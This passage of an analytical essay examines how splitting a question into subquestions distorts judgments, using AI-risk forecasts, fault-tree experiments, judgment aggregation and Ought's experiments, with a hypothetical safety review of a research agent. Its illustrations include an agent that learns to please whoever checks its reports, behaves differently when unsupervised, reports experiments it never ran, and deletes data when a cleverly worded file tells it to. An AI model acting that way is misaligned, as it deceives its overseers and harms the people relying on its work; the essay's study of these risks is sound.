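Explicit premises do let people find out where they differ. Rohin Shah, who wrote the Alignment Newsletter, assigned his own probabilities to Carlsmith's premises without looking at Carlsmith's and got 3%, which he later thought should be nearer 4%. He traced most of the gap to his greater optimism about possible remedies. Soares gave the three-premise version 85%, 95% and 95%, so readers can see that he and Carlsmith differ far more over the last two premises than over when the technology will arrive. Readers could not have learned this from the totals alone, 5% for Carlsmith and 77% for Soares. But Shah's 4% is weak evidence about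 whether the chain is biased, because he was answering the same six questions as Carlsmith.

A company can partly check whether its choice of subquestions is affecting the result by also asking the root question directly. Carlsmith describes a similar exercise in *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*. The forecasting company Good Judgment asked people with strong forecasting records about his premises, and also asked for the probability of an existential catastrophe from out-of-control AI, though this was not quite the same question the premises addressed. A gap between the two answers would show that the list of subquestions was affecting the result, which the answers to the list alone can't show, but it wouldn't show which answer is wrong.

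### The wording of a subquestion

Small differences in wording can change the answer even when two people split an argument in almost the same way. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI via Misaligned Power-Seeking* (2023) uses claims that it describes as closely related, but not identical, to Carlsmith's premises. His fourth premise requires power-seeking that does more than $1 trillion of damage. The review's version is that some capable, misaligned AI systems will seek power to achieve their goals, with no damage threshold and no mention of deployment. Someone could reasonably give Carlsmith's premise 65% and the review's claim 95%.

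The difference doesn't distort the final answer as long as the next subquestion makes up for it. Carlsmith gives his fifth premise 40%, which is the probability that things get much worse after a trillion dollars of damage. If the review's claim comes first instead, the next step has to cover everything from a single system seeking power to the permanent loss of human control, so its probability should be lower. Combining the review's claim with Carlsmith's 40% would raise the total from 5.1% to 7.5% with no new evidence about AI.

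Leaving the words "given the earlier premises" out of a subquestion can make the final answer wrong. Suppose two premises each have a 50% chance of being true and are always true or false together. The chance that both are true is 50%, because the second is certain once the first holds. Someone who considers each premise on its own will answer 50% twice, and multiplying those answers gives 25%.

People can also interpret the same subquestion differently. Soares chose to answer using his own notion of the AI systems worth worrying about, which didn't quite match the definition of an APS system. Carlsmith had warned that people who disagree about a premise may not mean the same thing by it. He added that the overall probability of humanity losing power by 2070 seemed less ambiguous, which would mean that splitting the question had made it vaguer.

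Phrasing a question as good or bad news may also affect the answer. Carlsmith wrote the optimistic versions of his argument partly because some people think it virtuous to be sceptical and give low probabilities to any claim. Such a person might give 40% to "aligned systems will be much harder to build" and 40% to "aligned systems won't be much harder to build", although the two must add up to 100%. If the decomposer asks about only one of these claims, the other implicitly gets 60%.

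The safety team makes similar choices. If it asks "Did the attackers find failures?", the answer will usually be yes, because good attackers nearly always find something. If it asks "Did the attackers find a failure that an engineer could trigger by accident?", the answer may be no. Both questions are sensible, but an answerer who doesn't know that the company is deciding about a research agent can't tell which one matters for the decision.

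### Where to stop splitting

A decomposer can always split a subquestion again, but wherever the splitting stops, somebody has to give an answer that the decomposition doesn't support. Carlsmith took the 65% for his first premise from his own forecast of AI progress, which the report does not discuss and which draws on research by his colleagues at Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker. He gave the last premise 95% and said he hadn't thought about it very much. He examined the four in between at length, but the first premise affects the product as much as any other, and replacing its 65% with Soares's 85% raises the total to 6.7%.

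Breaking a question down further can also distort the result. After answering three subquestions, Soares guessed that using six would produce a lower overall probability, and tried it. He gave 85%, 100%, 90%, 95%, 95% and 100%, which multiply to 69%, eight percentage points below his earlier figure. He took this as a sign that he himself had not allowed enough for the multiple-stage fallacy.

Rounding is probably part of the explanation, because Soares gave his answers to the nearest 5%. If someone splits a 95% answer into two equally uncertain steps, each must be about 97.5% to leave the product unchanged. Someone rounding to the nearest 5% has to choose between 95% and 100% for each step, and two answers of 95% multiply to about 90%. So a long chain needs more precision than people usually have about such questions. However, this was one person's quick test, and the result changed in the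 direction he expected.

Splitting a question finely also makes it easier to overlook what the pieces have in common. Carlsmith told Soares that he was thinking of revising his fifth premise, because a world in which AI does a trillion dollars of damage may have a higher chance of losing control completely than the 40% he had estimated. With the premises separated, he had treated the complete loss of control as a new uncertainty. Yudkowsky adds that a motivated sceptic will be tempted to list more stages. His most scornful example was Jeff Kaufman's estimate, in about 30 steps, of the chance that cryonics (freezing people in the hope of reviving them) would work. Kaufman later made a shorter version that left out the steps he thought very likely to succeed.

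For the research agent, the question "Does the model pass behavioural tests?" might cover twenty tests. An evaluator could look at all of them and report 90% confidence that nothing is wrong. The team could instead ask about each test separately and get 95% every time. If it treats the answers as independent and multiplies them, it gets 36%. The true figure could be well above that, though never above 95%, if the same cause would make several tests wrong at once. If the team instead records every 95% as a "yes" and requires twenty of them, the model passes with no sign of doubt. The evidence is the same in all three cases, and a manager who saw only the result would find it hard to tell how finely somebody had divided the question.

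### A vote that depends on the question

The last example also depended on the rule for recombining the answers. Such rules cause further trouble when several people answer, even if each person is consistent. Suppose three reviewers agree that the research agent is safe to use if and only if the tests would have revealed dangerous behaviour and the company could undo any damage.

| | The tests would have revealed dangerous behaviour | The company could undo any damage | The agent is safe to use |
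|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Reviewer B | Yes | No | No |
| Reviewer C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Every row is logically consistent except the last, where two of the three reviewers accept each premise but two of the three reject the conclusion. The company approves the agent if it asks the reviewers about the premises and applies the agreed rule, but turns it down if it asks them the root question. Whoever decides what they vote on therefore decides the result, without changing anyone's mind. B and C have different objections, neither of which has majority support, although refusing looks wiser to a cautious company because both reviewers object to something.

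This is the *discursive dilemma*, also called the doctrinal paradox. It came up first in legal theory, where a panel of judges may agree on each issue in a case but not on the verdict that follows. List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, proved that the trouble is not limited to majority voting. They looked for a procedure that turns the members' judgments into a complete and consistent set of judgments for the group, while meeting three conditions:

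- It works for any combination of judgments, provided that each member is consistent.
- It counts every member equally.
- It treats every statement alike, so that the group's judgment on a statement depends only on what the members think of that statement, and in the same way for each one.

For connected statements like those in the table, no such procedure exists.

The table is enough to prove this for three reviewers. Under the second and third conditions, whether the group accepts a statement can depend only on how many reviewers accept it. If two votes are enough, the group accepts both premises and also "the agent is not safe to use", which has the votes of B and C, so it contradicts itself. If two votes are not enough, the group rejects the premise about tests. Because its judgments must be complete, it then accepts the opposite, which only C believes, so one vote must be enough. But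 then the group contradicts itself again, because it accepts that the agent is safe, as A does, while rejecting a premise on which safety depends.

A group can avoid the problem by giving up one of the conditions. Voting only on the premises gives up the third, because the group then treats premises and conclusions differently. Letting one reviewer decide gives up the second. List (2002), in *A Possibility Theorem on Aggregation Over Multiple Interconnected Propositions*, relaxes the first. He shows that the problem disappears if the members can be lined up so that, for every statement, all who accept it are on one side and all who reject it are on the other. If C had rejected both premises, the reviewers could be ordered from trusting (A) to wary (C), and the majority would consistently accept the premise about tests, reject the one about damage and reject the conclusion. A company can't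 count on its reviewers' judgments fitting such an order.

Dietrich (2013), in *Judgment aggregation and agenda manipulation*, calls the set of statements a group considers the agenda, and notes that whoever sets the agenda can sometimes reverse the group's judgment by changing which statements are on it. He asked which voting procedures would prevent this manipulation, and found two requirements to be central. The first, independence, is that the group decides each statement using only its members' views on that statement. The second is that the group respects any consensus among its members, even an implicit one. For example, all three reviewers in the table believe that at least one of the premises is true, although nobody asked them about this, so a procedure that led the group to reject both would contradict what every member thinks.

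In the version published in 2016, Dietrich proves that for almost all agendas, the only procedures that satisfy both of these mild-sounding requirements are dictatorial, so one member's judgments always become the group's. Unless a company is willing to let one reviewer decide everything, it generally can't find a voting rule that meets both requirements, and it has to pay attention to who writes the agenda.

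Both theorems concern groups. A single reviewer with consistent judgments can't face the discursive dilemma, and the theorems add nothing new about a single reviewer who is inconsistent. But decomposition usually produces a group, because different people or AI systems answer different subquestions. It also tends to hide the conflict. An engineer who knows about the tests answers the first subquestion, someone who knows about backups answers the second, and nobody fills in the last column of the table. A company that puts each subquestion to several AI models and takes the majority answer also has a group. A separate problem is that models with similar training may make the same mistakes.

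### Keeping a question off the agenda

Dietrich's agenda setter may be trying to get a particular result, but political scientists have also studied a less deliberate kind of influence, which fits the safety team better. In *Two Faces of Power* (1962), Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz criticised colleagues who measured power by who won disputed decisions. They argued that people also exercise power by upholding values and procedures that keep certain issues from coming up.

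Bachrach and Baratz take one of their examples from Robert Dahl's study of New Haven, Connecticut. Dahl observed that a citizens' commission had never initiated or vetoed a proposal by the mayor, Richard Lee, and concluded that it had almost no power. Bachrach and Baratz replied that the record would look the same if the commission were so powerful that Lee never proposed anything it might object to. Nobody can tell from a list of decisions which explanation is right, because the proposals that would have settled the matter were never made. Someone who reviews the research agent's approval has a similar difficulty. The file has three subquestions, each carefully answered, and nothing in it shows whether anyone considered asking how much damage the company could undo.

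In a second article, *Decisions and Nondecisions*, Bachrach and Baratz (1963) called this "nondecision-making" and defined it as limiting decisions to "safe" issues by manipulating a community's values, myths, institutions and procedures. They did not think that domination always requires a plan, although the word "manipulating" suggests one. In a footnote to the earlier article, they accused Dahl of looking only for a conscious conspiracy and overlooking the possibility that those who dominate are unaware of it, simply because nobody has ever seriously challenged their position.

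A decomposer can change the final answer without intending to. The engineer who wrote the three subquestions may have chosen tests, probes and attacks because the company already had people who could do them. She wanted the right answer and had nothing to gain from leaving out the question about damage, but she left it out anyway. The people who each received one subquestion had no reason to notice, and they would have received the same subquestions if she had left it out on purpose to get the model approved sooner. A company that checks only whether its decomposer is honest will therefore miss most of the ways her choices can affect the verdict.

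The comparison with politics has a limit. In their second article, Bachrach and Baratz say that one party has power over another only when the two want different things and one gives way because it fears what the other might do. The engineer threatens nobody, and her colleagues may want exactly what she wants, so by this definition she has no power over them. Also, when a town's leaders keep an issue off the agenda, some residents usually know about it and would like to raise it. But if nobody at the company has thought about undoing damage, nobody will complain that the list is too short.

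## What happens to considerations that no subquestion covers

An incomplete list of subquestions would mislead even a perfectly coherent answerer, and a consideration left off the list usually stays off, because everyone who works on the question afterwards sees only what reaches them. Suppose the engineer who trains the probe for deception knows that the company's backups are unreliable. Nobody asked her about backups, and she doesn't know what her result is for, so she reports only on the probe. The manager then receives three reports, on tests, probes and attacks, and combines them using a rule written for those three.

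A missing subquestion is harder to catch than a wrong answer because it leaves no result to check. When an answer is wrong, a colleague can rerun the probe or ask why it disagrees with the attackers. The manager can still think of the missing consideration while reading, or an engineer can guess what her work is for and mention it. But the decomposition requires neither, and the limited context in factored cognition makes such remarks less likely.

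### A forgotten route to failure

Suppose the safety team lists three ways in which the research agent could do lasting damage in its first year: sabotage, honest error and hijacking by outsiders. Separate groups study them and put the chances at 5%, 4% and 3%. If the routes are independent, the total risk is

1 − (0.95 × 0.96 × 0.97) = 11.5%.

Nobody listed misuse by an employee, which has a 10% chance. Including it gives

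1 − (0.95 × 0.96 × 0.97 × 0.90) = 20.4%.

Every group correctly answered the question it received, but the true risk is more than 75% higher than the manager thinks. A second study of each route wouldn't help, because it would confirm the first.

The omission matters more as the team reduces the risks from the listed routes. If the team halves all three risks, to 2.5%, 2% and 1.5%, the reported total falls by about half, from 11.5% to 5.9%. The real total falls by only about a quarter, from 20.4% to 15.3%. If the team eliminated the listed risks, it would report zero risk for an agent that still had a 10% chance of doing lasting damage.

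Omitting a route to harm always makes a risk estimate too low, while omitting a condition that the harm depends on makes it too high. For example, an estimate of sabotage risk that ignores the monitors will be too high. If a company lists only routes, its omissions all lower the estimate, so it can't expect them to cancel out.

One precaution is to end the list with a line for everything else and give that a probability too. This works only if the person who estimates that probability makes it high enough to cover what the list leaves out.

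### A car that will not start

Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, in *Fault Trees* (1978, reprinted 2012), tested how well people do this. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) also describes the experiment. A fault tree is a diagram that starts from a failure and branches into its possible causes. The failure in this experiment was a car that won't start. The full tree had six main branches: the battery, the starting system, the fuel system, the ignition system, other engine problems, and mischief such as vandalism. Under each branch were specific causes, such as corroded battery terminals or a faulty starter motor. A seventh branch, "all other problems", had nothing under it.

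College students imagined 100 trips delayed by at least a minute because the car wouldn't start, and estimated how many of those delays each branch of a tree of possible causes would account for. One group saw the full tree, and two other groups saw pruned trees, each missing three of the six main branches. The instructions told everyone that the last line, "all other problems", was there because the categories probably didn't cover all possibilities. Students with a pruned tree should therefore have added the missing branches' share to that line. The researchers later repeated the experiment with professional car mechanics, who had about 15 years of experience on average.

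| Participants | Missing branches | Share given to "all other problems" | Share needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 93 students | None | 7.8% | – |
| 29 students | Starting, ignition, mischief | 14.0% | 46.8% |
| 26 students | Battery, fuel, engine | 22.7% | 61.1% |
| 13 mechanics | None | 6.0% | – |
| 16 mechanics | Starting, ignition, mischief | 21.5% | 44.1% |

The last column comes from the groups with the full tree. Students with the full tree gave 7.8% to "all other problems", 19.5% to the starting system, 14.4% to the ignition and 5.1% to mischief, a total of 46.8%. Students who couldn't see the starting system, ignition and mischief branches gave "all other problems" 14.0%. They spread most of the missing share over the branches they could see, giving the battery 43.2% instead of 26.4% and the fuel system 30.9% instead of 19.3%.

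A second study replicated these findings. It also found that people who saw a pruned tree gave a lower estimate of the overall chance that a car would fail to start, which matters even more for a safety decision than how they divided up the risk.

Slovic and colleagues describe the mechanics as almost as insensitive to the omissions as ordinary people, which seems a little harsh. With the same three branches missing, the mechanics moved about 41% of the missing share into the last line, compared with about 16% for the students. The groups of mechanics were small, so the difference may be partly chance. But *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment*, a later study of the same bias, also found that people who knew more about a subject were more accurate, though they still didn't adjust completely.

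If the manager allowed for the dishonest employee as the students allowed for the missing branches, she would enter about 1.6% for "everything else" instead of 10%. Her total would go up from 11.5% to 13%. Doing as well as the mechanics, she would enter about 4% and reach 15%, still well short of 20.4%. (This is only a rough guide, because the experiment measured shares of failures that had already happened.)

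The experiment compared participants' answers with each other rather than with repair records, so it shows that the groups disagreed but not which was closer to the truth. The full tree may have led people to give some branches too much weight. Fischhoff and colleagues found some support for this, since people thought a branch more important when it was presented as two.

### Why the last line gets too little

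In *Where Is the Fault in Fault Trees?*, Russo and Kolzow (1994) tested three explanations. People may not think of a cause when its branch is missing, which psychologists call a problem of availability. They may think of the cause but put it under a remaining branch because the categories are ambiguous. For example, if the ignition branch is missing, they might count a faulty spark plug as an engine problem. Or they may find the tree credible and assume that whoever drew it included a branch for every important cause.

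To separate these explanations, the two researchers varied the credibility of the cover story and studied how people came up with causes separately from how they sorted them into categories. They concluded that availability broadly threatens estimates of this kind, and that ambiguity adds to the problem whenever designers can't remove it from the categories. People had clear expectations about what a credible tree should look like, but those expectations explained none of the shortfall.

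This result is less convenient for a company than if people had trusted the diagram too much, because a warning that it might be incomplete could have corrected that. The students with the car had such a warning in their instructions, and they still didn't think of the missing causes.

Fox and Clemen suggest a different mechanism in *Subjective probability assessment in decision analysis* (2005). They argue that people start by giving every event on a list the same probability, and then adjust too little for what they know. If so, whoever breaks down a problem can make a topic seem more important by giving it more lines. Given a list with three kinds of outside attack and one line for sabotage, people would start at 75% for attacks and 25% for sabotage.

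This account explains why the visible branches of the car's fault tree gained so much when others disappeared, but it doesn't fit the last line, "all other problems", as well. With four lines, each would start at 25%. All three groups with a pruned tree should have given the last line far more than that but gave it less, so anyone who started at 25% must have adjusted in the wrong direction. Perhaps people divide the probability among the named causes and treat the last line as an afterthought. *Revisiting Partition Priming in judgment under uncertainty*, which repeated an experiment by Fox and Rottenstreich, supported the general effect but found that it depended more on context than expected. The study was a registered report, meaning that reviewers accepted its plan before the researchers had any results.

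### Support theory

Tversky and Koehler offered a more general explanation in *Support Theory* (1994). They proposed that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, not to the events themselves, so two descriptions of the same event can receive different probabilities. Each description has some amount of *support*, which is how strong the evidence for it seems to the person judging. Write s(H) for the support of a hypothesis H and s(A) for the support of its alternative. The judged probability of H is then

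P(H, A) = s(H) / (s(H) + s(A)).

According to the theory, *unpacking* a description, which means replacing it with a list of the possibilities it contains, generally increases its support. So unpacking H makes H seem more probable, and unpacking the alternative makes H seem less probable.

Suppose the manager wonders whether the research agent's first serious failure will be sabotage or something else, and that sabotage has a support of 3 and "something else" a support of 2. She will put the chance of sabotage at 3/5, or 60%. If a colleague then replaces "something else" with honest error, hijacking and misuse, which have supports of 2, 1 and 1, her estimate drops to 3/7, or about 43%, although she has learned nothing new about sabotage. In the car experiment, "all other problems" was not broken down either, so the theory predicts that people will give it too low a probability.

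Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues tested this in *Probability Judgment in Medicine* (1995) by asking 59 junior doctors at Stanford about a 22-year-old woman with pain in her lower right abdomen. Half gave probabilities for gastroenteritis, ectopic pregnancy and "none of the above". The other half had a longer list that also included appendicitis, a kidney infection and pelvic inflammatory disease. "None of the above" on the short list covers the same cases as those three added diagnoses and "none of the above" on the long list, so it should have received the same probability as those four options combined. On average, doctors gave it 50%, but gave the four options a total of 69%. The probability of gastroenteritis was 31% on the short list and 16% on the long one.

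The doctors allowed for much more than the students had with the car, perhaps because appendicitis comes to mind so easily for a patient like this. But forgetting is only one of the causes that Redelmeier and colleagues identify. In another test, 52 experienced doctors in Tel Aviv considered a 67-year-old man who had just had a heart attack. Each judged the probability of one of four outcomes: dying in hospital, leaving hospital but dying within a year, living between one and ten years, or living more than ten years. The averages were 14%, 26%, 55% and 69%, which add up to 164%. Forgetting is unlikely to explain this, since doctors know that a patient might live for another five years. Naming an outcome seems to draw attention to it and make it look more likely.

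When there were only two outcomes, the estimates added up to almost 100%. Medical students in Toronto put the same man's chance of surviving his stay in hospital at 78%, and a second group put his chance of dying there at 21%. This counts against the simpler explanation that people exaggerate the chance of whatever they are asked about, or take the question as a hint that the outcome is likely, because either tendency would have raised both figures.

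The effect also influenced decisions. Other students in Toronto read about a woman with lupus, a fever and a headache, and were told that many diagnoses were possible. When the only example was sinusitis, 20% recommended a scan of her head, compared with 32% when the text also named four other conditions, including bleeding inside the skull. A safety report that names only the routes the team has studied could affect a manager's decisions in the same way, even if it says explicitly that others exist.

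Support theory implies that the judged probabilities of two complementary events add up to 100%, but Idson, Krantz and colleagues, in *The Relation between Probability and Evidence Judgment*, report experiments in which the total was higher and others in which it was lower.

The theory also gives no reason to think a longer list is always more accurate. The doctors in Tel Aviv overestimated every outcome, compared with the rates in the medical literature, because it had been singled out. A team that lists thirty exotic ways for a research agent to fail may therefore make it look more dangerous than it is. Still, a colleague can find that mistake by going through the list and calling some of the routes far-fetched, whereas reading a list of three wouldn't reveal which routes it left out.

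### Branches that nobody drew

The researchers in the car experiment knew what they had removed, but people who draw real fault trees have no complete version to compare theirs with. Slovic and colleagues point out that even when an analysis of a reactor or a nuclear waste store looks objective, someone has to use educated intuition to decide how to structure the problem and which consequences to consider.

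Experts have overlooked risks in several engineering projects. The designers of the DC-10 airliner hadn't realised that a loss of pressure in the cargo compartment would destroy vital control systems. Dams and levees made floods rarer, but they also encouraged people to build on flood plains, and the average yearly damage went up. At the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama, the electrical cables for the safety systems ran too close together, and a single fire damaged all five emergency core cooling systems.

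Browns Ferry shows another way the calculation with three routes can fail. An analyst who correctly estimated each of the five cooling systems' chance of failure and multiplied the figures would still have got far too low a result, because one fire could disable all five. Similarly, one dishonest employee could both misuse the research agent and let outsiders in, and the listed 3% for hijacking would then also be too low.

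Engineers sometimes have a failure rate that doesn't depend on anyone's list of possible causes. About 1 in 300 new dams failed when the reservoir first filled, and this rate covers every cause, including those nobody had thought of. Even so, according to Slovic and colleagues, engineers typically didn't calculate failure probabilities for new dams. No company has deployed 300 comparable research agents and counted the disasters, so companies have to rely much more on such a list.

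### Outer and inner alignment

Researchers also decompose alignment itself, and a gap there can affect what a whole field works on. The best-known split is between *outer alignment*, which means specifying the right objective for training, and *inner alignment*, which means getting the model to adopt that objective. PhyseaWiki, an online reference site about AI, gives the example of an agent in a boat-racing game that went in circles collecting points instead of finishing the race. That is an outer failure, because points were a poor substitute for what the designers wanted.

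The inner half helped people notice a problem that is easy to miss when thinking only about objectives. Training selects for behaviour during training, and many different goals can produce the same behaviour. Suppose the company rewards its research agent for accurate reports and measures accuracy perfectly. The agent may come to care about accuracy, or about satisfying whoever checks the reports. Both versions would get perfect scores for as long as someone checks everything. They would behave differently once the agent worked alone for a week, and no improvement to the objective would have revealed the difference in advance. Someone who has this possibility in mind has much more reason to ask what probes show about the model's internal activity than someone who thinks only about the objective.

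Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, criticised the split between inner and outer alignment in a post titled *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two extremely hard problems*. He objects to a strategy that goes with the split, which the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI, 2023) summarised under the same title. Developers first capture what they want, to a very high degree, in a loss function, the score that training is meant to reduce. They then train the AI with it and get the AI to care exclusively about optimising that objective. Turner thinks every step contains either a serious but avoidable difficulty or an unnecessary assumption.

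Turner calls the first step "robust grading" and considers it unnatural, unnecessary and extremely hard. An intelligent agent that cares only about a score will look for anything that scores well, including plans its designers would hate, so the score has to be accurate for every plan the agent could find. He suspects that achieving this is harder than solving the whole alignment problem.

In his view, a loss function doesn't have to describe what people want, because its purpose is to shape the model. Parents who praise a child for sharing don't need a complete theory of kindness, and they would be disappointed if the child grew up caring only about praise. If the praise works, it does so by helping the child become someone who cares about others. Training might likewise produce a trustworthy research agent from a score that would be terrible to maximise. Solving outer and inner alignment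 in the strict sense would be one way to get such an agent, but a researcher who has to work on one of those two halves has no reason to look for another way.

This omission leaves out a route to success, which makes the problem look harder than it is and may send people to work on the wrong parts of it. The forgotten employee was a missing route to failure, and an omission of that kind makes an AI system look safer than it is. Turner's objection is convincing against treating the two halves as steps that every solution must include. It is less convincing against using them as a reminder of what can go wrong, because a flawed objective and a model with goals of its own would both still be worth looking for under Turner's approach.

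It can also be unclear which subquestion a failure belongs to, an ambiguity similar to the one Russo and Kolzow found in fault trees. Suppose the research agent reports on an experiment it never ran. One researcher calls this an outer failure, because the reviewers had rewarded convincing reports whether or not they were true. Another calls it an inner failure, because the agent was supposed to learn honesty from thousands of true reports and learned something else. If separate teams handle outer and inner failures, each can reasonably decide that the problem belongs to the other, and then nobody works on it even though the split nominally covers it.

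### What an imperfect split is good for

Abram Demski has considered several other ways to divide the problem in which one part is *objective robustness*. Roughly, this means that the model's behaviour keeps serving the training objective in situations unlike those in training. The advantage is that researchers can study how a model behaves in new situations without first establishing that it has an internal goal or what that goal is.

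Even a complete set of subproblems may be hard to work on separately. A training process has several components, including the data, the objective, the model's architecture and the training algorithm. Ideally each subproblem would involve only one or two of these, so that one team could change the objective and another the architecture without undoing each other's work. Outer and inner alignment don't divide this way, because new training examples, for instance, can change both what the objective rewards and what the model learns from it.

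*My decomposition of the alignment problem* explains why a clean division would be so useful. A design with ten choices and ten options for each has ten billion possible combinations. If the choices fall into two groups of five that don't affect each other, a researcher can search each group separately, with 100,000 combinations per group and 200,000 in total. The saving disappears if a choice in one group changes which option is best in the other. Researchers can't decide which choices are independent, because that depends on the problem.

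The post itself divides the problem by the information available at different stages of training. Before an AI has a detailed model of the world, its developers can look only for goals that would be desirable whatever concepts it ends up using and whatever people turn out to value. Afterwards, they can inspect that model and use what it contains about human values. The post assumes an AI with a separate search process that makes plans for whatever target it receives. According to the post, developers could sidestep the inner alignment problem if they could set that target directly. This is the kind of solution Turner has in mind, since it doesn't involve solving both halves of the standard split. But it depends on a new assumption, so this decomposition doesn't cover an AI without a separate search process.

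A split can help research even if nobody puts the parts back together. Logical induction, a method for assigning sensible probabilities to mathematical statements not yet proved or disproved, came about this way. Scott Garrabrant, who led the work, listed properties that such a method ought to have. He found systems with one property, then systems with several, and finally one with them all. The finished method doesn't contain a separate part for each property. He had used the list to decide what to try next, and could discard it once he had the answer.

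This is a good defence of splitting a research problem, where a bad list wastes time but researchers can write another one. It is a much weaker defence of the manager's list, because she must use it to reach a verdict on the research agent by a certain date. Garrabrant could also check the finished system against every property he cared about, but the manager has no finished answer to compare with her three reports.

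How a problem is first divided strongly affects which considerations come up. Paul Christiano has suggested separating situations in which a few bad decisions can do little lasting harm from those in which they could be catastrophic. To apply this to the research agent, the safety team would first have to find out how much of the agent's damage the company could reverse, the question missing from the team's own list. But Christiano's split would not lead the team to train a probe for deception.

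## Whether people can write the subquestions without AI help

The engineer on the safety team chose tests, probes and attacks without AI help, and Christiano's training loop also starts with a person thinking of a useful subquestion. Between 2018 and 2020, Ought ran experiments on whether people can divide up their thinking in this way. People filled every role, and the experiments used no machine learning.

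### Programming in ten-minute turns

Goldhaber and Evans, in *Solving math problems by relay*, describe an experiment that ran from September to November 2018. A programmer received a puzzle from Project Euler, a website of problems that require both a mathematical insight and a working program. One of the simpler puzzles is to count the ways to write 100 as a sum of at least two positive whole numbers. After ten minutes the programmer had to stop, and a new player took over with only the code so far and a shared document of notes. The relay ended when someone computed the right answer, which the website could confirm.

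Ten minutes is barely enough to read a hard puzzle and the notes, so most players could contribute only if an earlier player had left a self-contained piece of work. Each player answered subquestions from the previous player and broke the problem down for the next.

The 103 volunteers worked for 48 hours in total and solved four of the 40 problems they started. Someone working alone would have needed 20 to 90 minutes per problem. The longest chain had 41 players and still failed, probably because one line of the program handled the first digit of each number wrongly. The program was so large that such a mistake was hard to find in ten minutes.

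These numbers make the relays look worse than they were. Forty-eight hours over 40 problems is 72 minutes each, and one person might have needed that long. Fifteen of the problems had chains of five players or fewer, and many relays ran out of turns. Goldhaber and Evans conclude only that a relay of inexperienced players is "probably less efficient" than ordinary work on such puzzles, and they note that they made no rigorous comparison. Players quickly built on each other's work to solve one puzzle, and on another their answer was off by about one part in a hundred million.

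One of the players later said that a turn sometimes began with a ten-page document that recorded everything people had tried but gave no clear next step, and reading it could take the whole ten minutes. The player made the most progress when somebody had left a definite task, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers, which required no understanding of the full puzzle. So ten minutes was seldom enough to write a good subquestion, though it was enough to answer one. A reader suggested that every few turns a player should only organise the notes for the others, which would amount to appointing a decomposer. The players of at least one relay had thought of this themselves. Ought did not continue with the relay, so nobody found out how much a decomposer would have helped.

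The relay was also easier than the safety team's task because the website rejected the players' answer if they had overlooked something essential, so they knew to keep looking. The safety team gets no such feedback on its verdict about the research agent until the agent is in use.

### Judging an argument one step at a time

In a later experiment, Ought (2020) had people with all the time and context they needed write the breakdown. An Ought employee read a whole film review by Roger Ebert and made a claim about it that was either very likely true or very likely false, such as that the film takes a progressive stance on gender relations. The same employee then wrote a tree of supporting subclaims, each with quotations from the review. Someone else who had read the review chose quotations to rebut each step. Participants who hadn't read the review then judged single steps. Some saw a subclaim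 with its quotations and estimated how likely it was to be true. Others saw the main claim and its subclaims, and estimated how likely the main claim was to be true if all the subclaims were.

Under the recombination rule, one unconvincing step was enough to reject the whole claim. Ought analysed 49 trees, averaging about four steps each, and collected 2,722 judgments, including those on simpler versions of the same arguments.

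| What the judges worked from | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 2 of 25 | 0 of 26 | 55% |
| The claim with quotations | 9 of 25 | 2 of 26 | 65% |
| Single steps of a tree with subclaims | 10 of 24 | 1 of 25 | 69% |

Someone who rejected every claim in the last row would have been right 51% of the time, so the trees did help. But the size of the gain depends on the settings for combining the judges' estimates. Ought chose these after seeing the data, and another choice lowered accuracy from 69% to 55%. The experiment also couldn't show that adding subclaims worked better than giving the judges quotations alone.

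Ought examined nine false claims that the procedure had accepted under one setting. In eight of them, the judges had failed to notice that a key piece of evidence was missing. One claim was that a reviewer was glad a film's political statement had spread around the world despite a ban in China. The subclaims covered the film's politics, its criticism of Chinese communism, its stormy reception, and the reviewer's excitement that it was spreading. Together they seem to prove the claim, but the reviewer was excited about the film's artistic treatment of history. No subclaim specified which aspect of the film the reviewer was glad about. The person writing rebuttals couldn't point out this gap, because the rules allowed only quotations from the review.

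Splitting also lost context. Another claim was that a film featured a group of high-school activists, and the supporting quotations called them "rich kids" and "brats". The reviewer was using those words for immature adults. Anyone who read the whole review could tell, but the clues were scattered across perhaps 5,000 characters, and a rebuttal could be no longer than 200.

People who had read everything still wrote faulty trees. The procedure rejected 12 true claims, and mistakes by the people who wrote the trees contributed substantially to 8 of those rejections. Some claims were ambiguous, and some subclaims were more specific than the argument needed. These writers had chosen their own claims, had been told to pick ones that suited a small tree, and already knew whether each claim was true. The engineer at the AI company has a harder job, because she must divide up a question whose answer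 she doesn't know. The relay players had to do that too, but they had only ten minutes. Neither experiment tested someone with plenty of time and an open question, which is the usual situation for a person planning alignment research.

### The case that people split problems badly

In what he called an uncharitable rant, John Wentworth argued in 2022 that the relay had confirmed something anyone who has worked at a company already knows. He warned readers that his considered opinions were kinder. One participant had told him that the notes were mostly useless, that people kept repeating each other's work, and that eventually someone would ignore the document and solve the whole problem in one turn, which Wentworth remembered as lasting about five minutes. Goldhaber and Evans's account supports the complaint about the notes, but at least one of the four solutions came from players who built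 on earlier work.

Most of Wentworth's evidence comes from ordinary business. Suppose a business owner and a lawyer draw up a contract. The owner knows what the business needs but not which details matter legally, and the lawyer has the opposite problem. Both are honest and want a good contract, yet Wentworth expects an owner who is also an expert in contract law to write a much better one. He also expects a product designer who can program to do much better than a designer and an engineer who have to explain things to each other. For centuries, people have had strong economic reasons to solve this problem, but he doesn't think they have found a general solution.

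A commenter who had worked on hardware design teams explained why in more detail. Ten people can design a better device than any one of them could, but in the commenter's experience they have to keep explaining things to each other until their knowledge overlaps heavily. This is because every abstraction leaks. An abstraction is a simplified description of one part of a system, meant to let everyone else ignore the details, and it leaks when one of those details matters elsewhere. Sometimes the best solution to a problem with a laser is a different algorithm. A problem with a chip may disappear once somebody realises that the customer's requirements aren't quite what the team had assumed. The commenter expects that the project would collapse if 100 people each spent a tenth of the time on it, because nobody would understand enough to notice such connections.

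The research agent could easily have a problem of this kind. Suppose the attackers find that a cleverly worded file makes the agent delete data. Better backups might solve this with less effort than further training, but the attackers have only been told to look for failures, and the people in charge of backups never hear about the file.

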